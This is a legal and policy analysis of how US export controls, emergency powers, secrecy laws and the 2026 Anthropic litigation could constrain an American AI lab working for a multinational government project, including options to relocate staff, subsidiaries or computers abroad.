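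The order currently looks legally weakest where it cut off ordinary users and strongest where it kept foreign employees away from the model weights. An international project would therefore have a respectable case against a similar order if it only queried an American lab's models, but a poor one if it wanted the weights.

### Why no court has decided the question

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and its platform depended on Anthropic's models. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

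Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority under statutes including the one behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). House members asked the Commerce Department about the order in a letter dated June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court is publicly known to have ruled since on whether access to a model is an export.

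The legal theory remains untested, and the government can use it again. Commerce imposed and lifted the controls in less time than most courts would need to hear the case. HSF Kramer advises companies in a similar position that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. That seems right for a company that wants access to its product restored, but it means the disputes most likely to clarify the law tend to end before a judge decides them.

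A lab that did sue might still lose. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a divided federal appeals court accepted the government's national-security reasons for excluding the company's models from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

### The voluntary system for reviewing new models

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for reviewing new models. Security agencies would build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers could then give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", the organizations that would get the model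 early.

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Such a requirement would have needed a basis in statute, and the legal publication Just Security notes that Trump did not invoke one.

The June letter gave companies a strong reason to volunteer. Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS can restrict the spread of a company's models if it skips the process. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release by July 8.

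Two think tanks, the left-leaning Center for American Progress (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*) and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (*What Should Be Done*, 2026), see these events as the start of a licensing regime. In July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organizations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to a reprint of that report (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

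In early August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for these reviews but did not publish it. The most important unknown for an international project is whether the framework limits what a lab may share with other governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unanswered on October 13, and no public answer is known to have appeared since.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had reviewed them, which suggests that the government wanted a say in foreign access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, adds that the White House wanted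 to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

By then Anthropic had released one model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and would let the companies give Britain early access again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

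The British episode resembles the situation of an international project more closely than the June order does, because the recipient was an allied government's own agency. The White House also did not need a license requirement. It made a request to companies that had seen in June what Commerce could do if they refused.

### What an international client might have changed

If Anthropic's client had been a group of ten governments, that group could have objected to the order. The United States might care more about offending nine treaty partners than about inconveniencing foreign customers, and the October reversal shows that it will sometimes change its mind about an ally's access. But the diplomatic pressure in June had no visible effect on when Commerce released the models. Commerce did so after Anthropic had satisfied its security concerns, and American institutions got access first.

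In another way, the client would be easier to cut off. Anthropic had to shut down its models for everyone because it could not tell foreign users from American ones, so the order also hurt American businesses, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. A contractor lab would know exactly who worked for the project, so it could close those accounts and keep serving its American customers. The government would then face much less pressure at home. Anthropic itself may be able to cut off only foreign users next time, because it has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality.

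The government's stated worry was about a jailbreak, so Anthropic could also train a better filter, offer it to officials for testing and ask them to restore foreign access. In the invented example, the US government objects to the project having the weights at all, and no filter the lab could train would address that objection.

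## Could the lab escape by moving its staff, subsidiary or computers abroad?

A lab that expected its government to object might act before the dispute began by sending its engineers to Norway, putting the work in a Norwegian subsidiary, or training the model on computers there. Each move would weaken one of the links that give the United States jurisdiction but leave the others in place. The lab would mainly gain a second government with something on its own territory to protect, and the events of 1982 suggest that this can help a great deal.

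### Moving the staff

Section 744.6 regulates people's activities, unlike most of the EAR, which regulates items. It applies to "U.S. persons", a category that includes US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals wherever they live, companies organized under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. If all 1,000 of the lab's technical staff moved to Oslo, the 300 foreign persons would stop being "U.S. persons" when they left the country, but the section would still apply to the other 700.

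What those 700 may not do without a license is set out in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*. They may not "support" any of the following:

- nuclear explosive devices, except in a list of exempt countries
- missiles in certain countries
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere
- whole plants for making certain chemical-weapons ingredients, outside a group of partner countries
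- military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries

In March 2021, BIS spelled out that "support" broadly includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help one of the listed uses, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don’t Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons* (2024). An American can therefore break the rule just by doing their job, even if nothing of American origin is involved.

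But the list of uses is narrow, and training a general-purpose model for a group of friendly governments is not on it. As the rule stands, the American engineers in Norway could carry on unless they knew that their work might help a weapons program or one of the listed intelligence services. (The know-how they brought from California would still be subject to the EAR, so BIS could restrict what they taught their colleagues.)

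BIS can also extend the rule quickly by informing US persons, individually or by public notice, that they need a license because an activity "could involve" support for a listed use. It can give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

In October 2022 BIS used this power on a whole industry by requiring Americans to get a license to supply or service advanced chip factories in China. It reasoned that this work could involve support for weapons of mass destruction, although the link between a chip factory and such weapons is indirect. The same reasoning would fit a frontier AI model at least as well, since the labs test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

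There are two reasons to doubt that BIS would go this far against a project of allies. First, in October 2023, a year after it introduced the chip controls, BIS added an exclusion for individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless the company has a majority owner headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Second, the 2018 export control statute ties BIS's power over US persons to a list of weapons and foreign military, security and intelligence services, so a general ban on Americans working for foreign AI projects would probably need a different legal basis.

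If BIS sent such a notice, it would work much like an order to stop, because license applications to support military intelligence face a presumption of denial. A willful violation of the export control statute is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Few engineers would take that risk for their employer's contract, especially if they hoped to return home.

### Moving the work to a foreign subsidiary

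The lab could instead set up a Norwegian company to employ the staff and sign the contract with the project. Under the EAR's definition, that company would not be a US person, even if its American parent owned every share. The United States tried to control foreign subsidiaries of American companies in 1982, but its European allies opposed the controls until it withdrew them.

The Soviet Union was then building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply the turbines and compressors. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those that made such equipment under license with American technology. Many of these companies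 had signed their contracts before the controls existed.

Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, had agreed to supply 21 compressors. It suspended the work to comply with the American rules. On August 23 the French government ordered it to deliver under a 1959 requisition ordinance, and within days the first three compressors were on a ship at Le Havre. The Commerce Department promptly barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology. Dresser asked a federal court in Washington to block the penalty and lost. Britain used a blocking statute to make its own companies honor their contracts, and the Commerce Department penalized British, Italian and West German suppliers too.

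A Dutch court compelled delivery, as the French government had done by decree. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, had sold 2,400 strings of geophones (ground sensors used in oil exploration) to a French buyer that intended them for the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver, citing the American rules. On September 17, 1982, the president of the District Court in The Hague ordered it to deliver anyway.

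The court in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles v. Sensor Nederland* considered several possible grounds for American jurisdiction. It rejected nationality because Sensor was organized under Dutch law and had its seat in the Netherlands, and a 1956 treaty between the two countries recognized such a company as Dutch. It also held that the United States could not rely on protecting its own security or on harmful effects within its territory, because a shipment of geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union was not closely enough connected to either.

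The court left open a different answer for foreign companies that Americans set up to evade an embargo, but it saw no sign that Sensor was one. This is a problem for the lab because its Norwegian subsidiary, unlike an ordinary business such as Sensor, would exist largely in anticipation of a dispute. The lab would want a better reason for the subsidiary, such as being near the data center.

Reagan lifted the controls on November 13, less than five months after he had extended them. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied being part of any such agreement. The European governments had more or less won. Norway might not do as well on its own, because those governments acted together, over a project that mattered a great deal to them, and against an ally that needed them for the rest of its Soviet policy.

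The dispute also shows roughly what a host state can and cannot get. France could get compressors that Dresser France had already built. It could also give the company a legal reason to disobey Washington, and probably some political cover. But it could not make the United States keep supplying Dresser France, which mattered because European suppliers relied on American parts. For instance, the makers of the pipeline's turbines used rotors designed by General Electric, and only one French company had a license to make those rotors.

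In the invented example, Norway could order the subsidiary to give the project any weights and code on machines in Norway. The nine members would have a working model if the subsidiary had a complete copy and enough people who understood it. But if the subsidiary relied on its parent in California for new training methods, security fixes and senior researchers, nobody could easily improve the model, and in late 2026 such a model might be behind the frontier within months. A subsidiary's value therefore depends mostly on how much the parent has already transferred to it, and the parent can make those transfers only while its government allows them.

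### Moving the computers

After 1982 the United States continued to hold that its export controls can apply to goods made abroad with American technology. The modern version of this idea is the *foreign direct product rule*, in section 734.9 of the EAR. Under this rule, a foreign-made item that meets two conditions is subject to the EAR, even if it has never been in the United States and contains no American parts. First, the item must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Second, the item, its destination or its buyer must fall within one of several categories.

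For AI chips, the answer to the first question is nearly always yes, because the advanced factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American machines and design software. If the project designed its own chips in Europe to avoid buying from Nvidia, it would still need one of those factories to make them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also widened the second step. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, it expanded the destinations that the rule for advanced chips covers, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. Morrison Foerster says BIS kept this worldwide scope when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. In December 2024, BIS had also created further direct product rules to make it harder for certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips.

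The chips in the Norwegian data center would therefore be subject to the EAR wherever the project bought them. For now this would have little effect on the project, because the licensing rules for advanced chips apply to particular groups of countries and customers, and Norway is in none of them. But BIS could impose a license requirement on a single project by letter, and the letter could also cover chips already in Norway, including any that the lab owned and planned to hand over to the project.

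Norway could ignore such a letter and keep the machines running, but the project would then have to manage without American repairs, software updates and replacement chips. That might be tolerable for a year or two. It would cripple a project that wanted to stay at the frontier, because the project would also miss each new generation of chips.

Training the model in Norway might still help. Now that BIS has removed the control on weights, a model trained there could fall outside the EAR even though the chips used to train it were subject to those rules.

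### The November 2026 rule on data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

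The threshold is 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A BIS rule of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, puts Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X below 21,000 TPP each, so a customer would need at least 572 of them to pass the threshold. Nvidia lists its newer B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 36,000 TPP, so 334 of those would be enough.

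These numbers are small for a frontier project. If the data center in Norway had 100,000 chips, each rated at just under 21,000 TPP, a Chinese customer using about 0.6% of them would exceed the threshold.

BIS has also closed some ways around the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count as one if a network lets them share work and data as a unified whole, so splitting the machines between Norway and Sweden might not help. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, even if its current owner had no part in the original purchase. The usual allowance for foreign products with only a little American content does not apply.

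The project in the example has no Chinese member, so the rule would not affect it. Suppose, however, that China joined and sent a Chinese AI company to take part. The result would then depend on what the company did there:

| Role of the Chinese company | Would the November rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Has its own share of the computers, above the threshold | Yes |
| Has its own share, below the threshold | No, though the project would have to keep track of its use |
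| Takes part in training runs that the project controls | Unclear; BIS could say that the computing is partly for the company |
| Owns a minority stake in the project and uses no computers | Probably not, but suppliers would have to look into the stake |

An equal share for each of ten members would give the company 10,000 of the 100,000 chips, putting it well into the first row. The arrangement in the third row is the most likely and the hardest to judge. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as covering computing power provided "to or for" companies headquartered in the listed countries, and a project that trains a model for all its members is arguably training it for each of them. China's membership as a state would be less of a problem, because the rule is about companies.

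The fourth row matters because BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. A Chinese company with a tenth of the votes would not normally be anyone's ultimate parent, but a cautious chip supplier might still ask BIS for a license before shipping, which would give the US government a chance to refuse.

The license requirement applies to all chips for the data center, so one Chinese company's participation could hold up the supply for all ten members. The Chinese company could not easily bring its own chips either. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is in a third country. This requirement has no minimum quantity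 like the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

### How the rule puts pressure on host states

In 1982 the United States punished companies that obeyed their host governments. The November rule goes further by threatening the governments themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports from them, adding chip licensing requirements or lowering their status under US export controls. Commerce may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List, which restricts their access to goods and technology subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

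These threats concern evasion of one rule about Chinese access, so Norway would not face them merely for protecting a project of allies. But they show which tools are available, and a country with many data centers could lose far more if they were used against it than it would gain by protecting one project.

BIS also now requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American lab could therefore equip a data center in Singapore more easily than the international project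 that had hired it could.

The US government got suppliers to stop shipments quickly without entering any building abroad. By December 4, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. These reports come from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which adds that banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

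Enforcement is far from perfect. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total, enough for several very large data centers. But a treaty project could hardly rely on smuggling, because ten finance ministries would be checking its accounts.

The way the rule was made should also worry anyone planning a decades-long project, because the rules could change after the project chooses its site but before it buys its chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS, and it took effect three days after the government made the text public. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 statute to skip the usual advance notice and comment period.

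### Reincorporating the whole company abroad

If partial moves leave too many links in place, the lab could try to cut them all. It would make a Norwegian or Swiss company its parent, move its headquarters and senior managers there, and close or sell most of its American business.

Moving the parent company abroad would change more than any of the other moves. The United States could no longer treat the parent as an American company, and its courts would have much less to seize. The directors would be harder to charge if they lived abroad, although those who were American citizens would still be US persons. The new home state would gain the corresponding powers. If the lab moved to Norway, the Norwegian government would have authority over both the company and the data center, and the other partners might then worry about Norway as they had about the United States.

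American export law would still apply to much of what the lab took abroad. Its existing code and weights would be of US origin, and *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025) explains that American items remain subject to controls on their use and users even if they are not on the control list. The lab's chips would remain subject to the EAR. The lab would also lose the advantages that BIS gives to companies headquartered in the United States, such as the exemption for data centers in Singapore.

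The lab could eventually overcome the first of these problems by writing new code and training new models abroad, but its researchers would have to be careful about reusing methods they had developed in California.

Moving abroad would be a very large export, subject to mostly the same rules as a handover to the project. In early December 2026 the lab would probably not need a license to send its weights, source code and know-how to Norway or Switzerland, but it would need the State Department's approval to send any military technical data. If the lab designed its own AI chips, it might also need a license or a license exception to send the designs abroad, because BIS controls that technology.

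The lab might need permission beyond export licenses. If foreign governments or investors took control of it as part of the move, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, could examine the deal, and the president could block it.

The lab can send weights and know-how abroad without a license, but that freedom is also what BIS could change fastest. A frontier lab cannot move abroad in secret, because it would have to tell its shareholders, landlords, cloud providers and 1,000 technical staff, and the work would take many months. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June letter. A similar letter sent halfway through a move would leave the lab with a new headquarters in Oslo and most of its technology still in California.

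The lab would have the best chance of moving abroad early, while its models were still too weak for its home government to care where they went. But governments would have little reason to hire the lab at that stage.

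## Could the home government order the lab to stop work, change sides or keep secrets?

Export controls let the US government stop the lab from giving its technology to foreigners. In a serious dispute, officials might also want the lab's staff and computers for themselves, an end to its contract with the project, or its silence about what they had asked for. The government has broad powers to put its own orders first and to cut off a foreign client, but narrower power to make a private company keep secrets.

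| Power | What triggers it | Longest prison term | How courts get involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (priority orders) | The president considers the work necessary or appropriate for national defense | 1 year | The company sues or fights a prosecution |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | 20 years | The company or client sues, but judges rarely question the emergency itself |
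| Invention Secrecy Act | An agency thinks that publishing a patent application would harm national security | 2 years | The applicant appeals to the Commerce secretary, and can sue for compensation |
| Classification | Officials classify information that the government owns, controls or had produced | 10 years for most disclosures, up to life for passing defense secrets to a foreign government | Mostly in criminal cases |
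| Atomic Energy Act | Information falls into certain nuclear categories, whoever produced it | Life | The government seeks an injunction or prosecutes |
| Supply-chain exclusion | An official finds a "supply chain risk" | None, but the company loses government business | The company goes to an appeals court or a district court, depending on the statute |

### An order to serve the US government first

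Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to mobilize industry. Presidents of both parties have since used it so widely that Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

Under section 101, the president can require a company to accept a government contract and perform it before any other. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which could mean deciding who uses a data center. "National defense" includes energy, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an order for AI that defends power grids would easily qualify.

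Suppose the US government places such an order with the lab in the invented example, for six months of work that requires security clearances. If the order takes up all 700 technical staff who are not foreign persons, the project is left with the 300 who are, and BIS can restrict their access to the code by letter. The government would not have cancelled anything, but the project would have to wait, perhaps until its model was out of date.

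The project could not recover much from the lab, either. Section 707 protects a company from damages for anything that results from complying with an order under the act. A Norwegian court or an arbitration panel in Switzerland might reject that defense, but the project would still have trouble collecting an award because most of the lab's money is in American banks.

The power has gaps. It does not cover employment contracts, so the government cannot stop engineers from resigning even if it orders their company to do a job. It also has little direct force over the project's machines in Norway. Under Commerce's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale.

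Under that last rule, the government and the lab could argue at length over whether a model without the lab's usual restrictions is the lab's normal product on different terms or a new product. The lab could also say that it does not sell the project's model, since the project owns it. The government would probably respond by ordering training work, which the lab does sell.

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. In 2018 Congress extended it to September 30, 2025, and after that date the priority power has depended on further extensions. President Trump was still using the act in 2026, but not every use is good evidence that the priority power was in force. On June 11, for example, he found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply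 chains*. That wording comes from section 708, a permanent provision that lets competing companies make voluntary agreements.

CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* describes the administration's October plan to spend money under the act on fuel production. The plan is a better sign that the act's priority power was available in late 2026, because its funding and priority powers normally expire together. The priority power was probably still in force, but a lab that received an order should have its lawyers check the expiry date first.

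### An order to stop dealing with the client

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency, the government can block or regulate transactions in any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if the property or the person handling it is under US jurisdiction.

The project fits this description very well because nine of its ten members are foreign governments, and they have an interest in the contract, the money in the project's American bank accounts and any model the project owns. If the lab keeps a copy of that model in California, the US government could freeze it there. Under MacAskill's plan the project owns the models, which protects it against the lab but makes this power easier to use. An American lab training its own model for American customers would be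 much harder to stop under IEEPA.

The project's treaty would not necessarily help, since the United States has used the same act against officials of the International Criminal Court.

The most promising defense is the act's exception for informational materials, which bars even indirect regulation of their import or export in any format. The act's examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal district courts relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

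The project could argue that weights are also information, since they are a file of numbers. But Congress left some export-controlled material out of the exception, so a new BIS control on the weights might remove the protection. The Treasury also reads the exception as covering only existing works, not work made to order for a sanctioned customer. On that reading, the lab might be allowed to send the project a finished research paper but not to train the project's next model.

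### An order to keep secrets from the client

No general statute lets the government order a private company to hide its own unclassified work from a customer, so the government has to use one of several narrower rules. Government demands for data are different, and often come with gag orders.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone files a patent application. If an agency head thinks disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation for damage the order causes. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and go to prison.

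A lab can mostly avoid secrecy orders under the US Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for patents and treating its methods as trade secrets. The act would be more of a nuisance if the project wanted its own patents. The lab would need a license to file abroad for an invention made in the United States, unless it had filed at home and waited six months without receiving a secrecy order.

The US government cannot normally classify private work either. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A model that the lab trained with the project's money on the project's computers would not usually meet any of these conditions.

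The home government can therefore keep something from the client most easily by giving the lab a classified contract. Frontier labs already do classified work. Anthropic, for instance, received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In the invented example, the six-month priority order could be classified. The cleared staff would know what they were working on, but the 300 foreign persons and the project's own engineers would not. The project would notice that its training run was late, and the lab could tell it very little about why. If the lab had promised to report every government order to the project, it would have to break either that promise or American criminal law. The government would find it harder to use a lab with no clearances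 in this way, but the project might not be able to find a frontier lab without them.

Nuclear information is the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, *Restricted Data* includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government went to court under the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer with no security clearance. A federal judge in Wisconsin granted an injunction, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

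An advanced model might derive Restricted Data independently. Anthropic has blocked its Claude models from helping to make nuclear weapons, but restricting a model's answers does not necessarily remove the underlying information from its weights. The government could argue that weights containing such information are themselves Restricted Data. No court is publicly known to have considered this argument, and it may be too broad, since it would also apply to models already in wide use. But few executives would want to test it by sending the weights to a project run by nine foreign governments, because disclosing Restricted Data to give a foreign nation an advantage carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

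### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, tried in early 2026 to make Anthropic change its terms. The department had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

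On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, pointed out that these threats were inconsistent because the company could hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

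Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

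Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they remained in force. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about working with it. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the official who had written the justification for it emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, the company's new model.

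### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The wording of the statutes matters a good deal:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | The same first two acts, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
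| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result by December 2026 | Anthropic won on August 27 | The government won on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Lin blocked all the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She held that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

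In the memo, the official had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The government then dropped that argument and said that a future version might be poisoned. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling defense contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

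The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was much more deferential. On April 8 it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the exclusion, two to one.

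Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, so the free-speech claim failed. It also thought prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough for due process.

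The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had in mind deliberate subversion by deceptive means. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, warns that under the majority's reading a company can become a supply-chain risk by enforcing ordinary license terms.

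An international project would have a problem if the home government penalized the lab for following the project's rules. Suppose the ten members agree that nobody may use their model for autonomous weapons, and the lab builds this rule into the model. If the Department of War wanted to buy services based on the model, it could treat the rule as a supply-chain risk and exclude the lab from its contracts, even though the members had set the rule and the United States had voted on it.

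The law may still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably take this one. The government's appeal of Lin's March order has been on hold at both sides' request. In July, a defense spending bill contained language against designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to a forum post, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

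The dispute is good evidence that a large lab can survive its government's anger, since Anthropic kept its two restrictions and stayed in business. It is weaker evidence about legal commands, because Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. In June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a license requirement backed by criminal penalties, the company complied within hours. A contractor lab could probably refuse to sell to its home government if the project paid enough, but defying a legal order would be harder.

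### Limits the lab could invoke

The best-known limit on presidential orders to companies comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure. Congress had allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

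Lawyers mostly remember the case for Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. An order to the lab under the Defense Production Act would start from the strongest position. If the president told the lab to hand over the weights and work for the Pentagon without relying on a statute, the lab would have an argument much like the steel companies'.

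Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to seize property lapse in 1953, which would help the lab. The Selective Service Act still allows the president to take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it was written for "articles or materials", and a court might not count AI training as either.

The government therefore needs a statute that covers the order it wants to give. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, even though the act lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. A lab could cite that decision to challenge an order that relied on a broad reading of a similarly general word.

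*Youngstown* did not help Anthropic, however. Lin rejected outright only one of the company's claims, that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. She held that exceeding statutory authority is not automatically a constitutional violation, and that Anthropic had not shown the president lacked background authority to issue the directive. The steel companies were resisting a seizure of their property, whereas Trump was telling federal agencies what not to buy.

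Free speech is a less certain defense. Lin's ruling protects a lab that the government punishes for public criticism, but only if the lab can prove the motive, and the D.C. Circuit found no such violation on closely related facts. The lab might also argue that an order to keep its code or weights secret restricts its speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but people don't read weights the way they read source code. Even if a court extended the protection to weights, it could still uphold a restriction that served a strong enough security interest.

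Property claims are stronger, but the usual remedy is money. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can count as property. The lab might be paid for a model the government took, but it would not usually get the model back.

### Limits the client could invoke

The client could argue in an American court that no statute authorized the government's order, as Legion LegalTech did in June. A foreign client can generally bring this claim too, if the order harms it and no statute blocks the suit.

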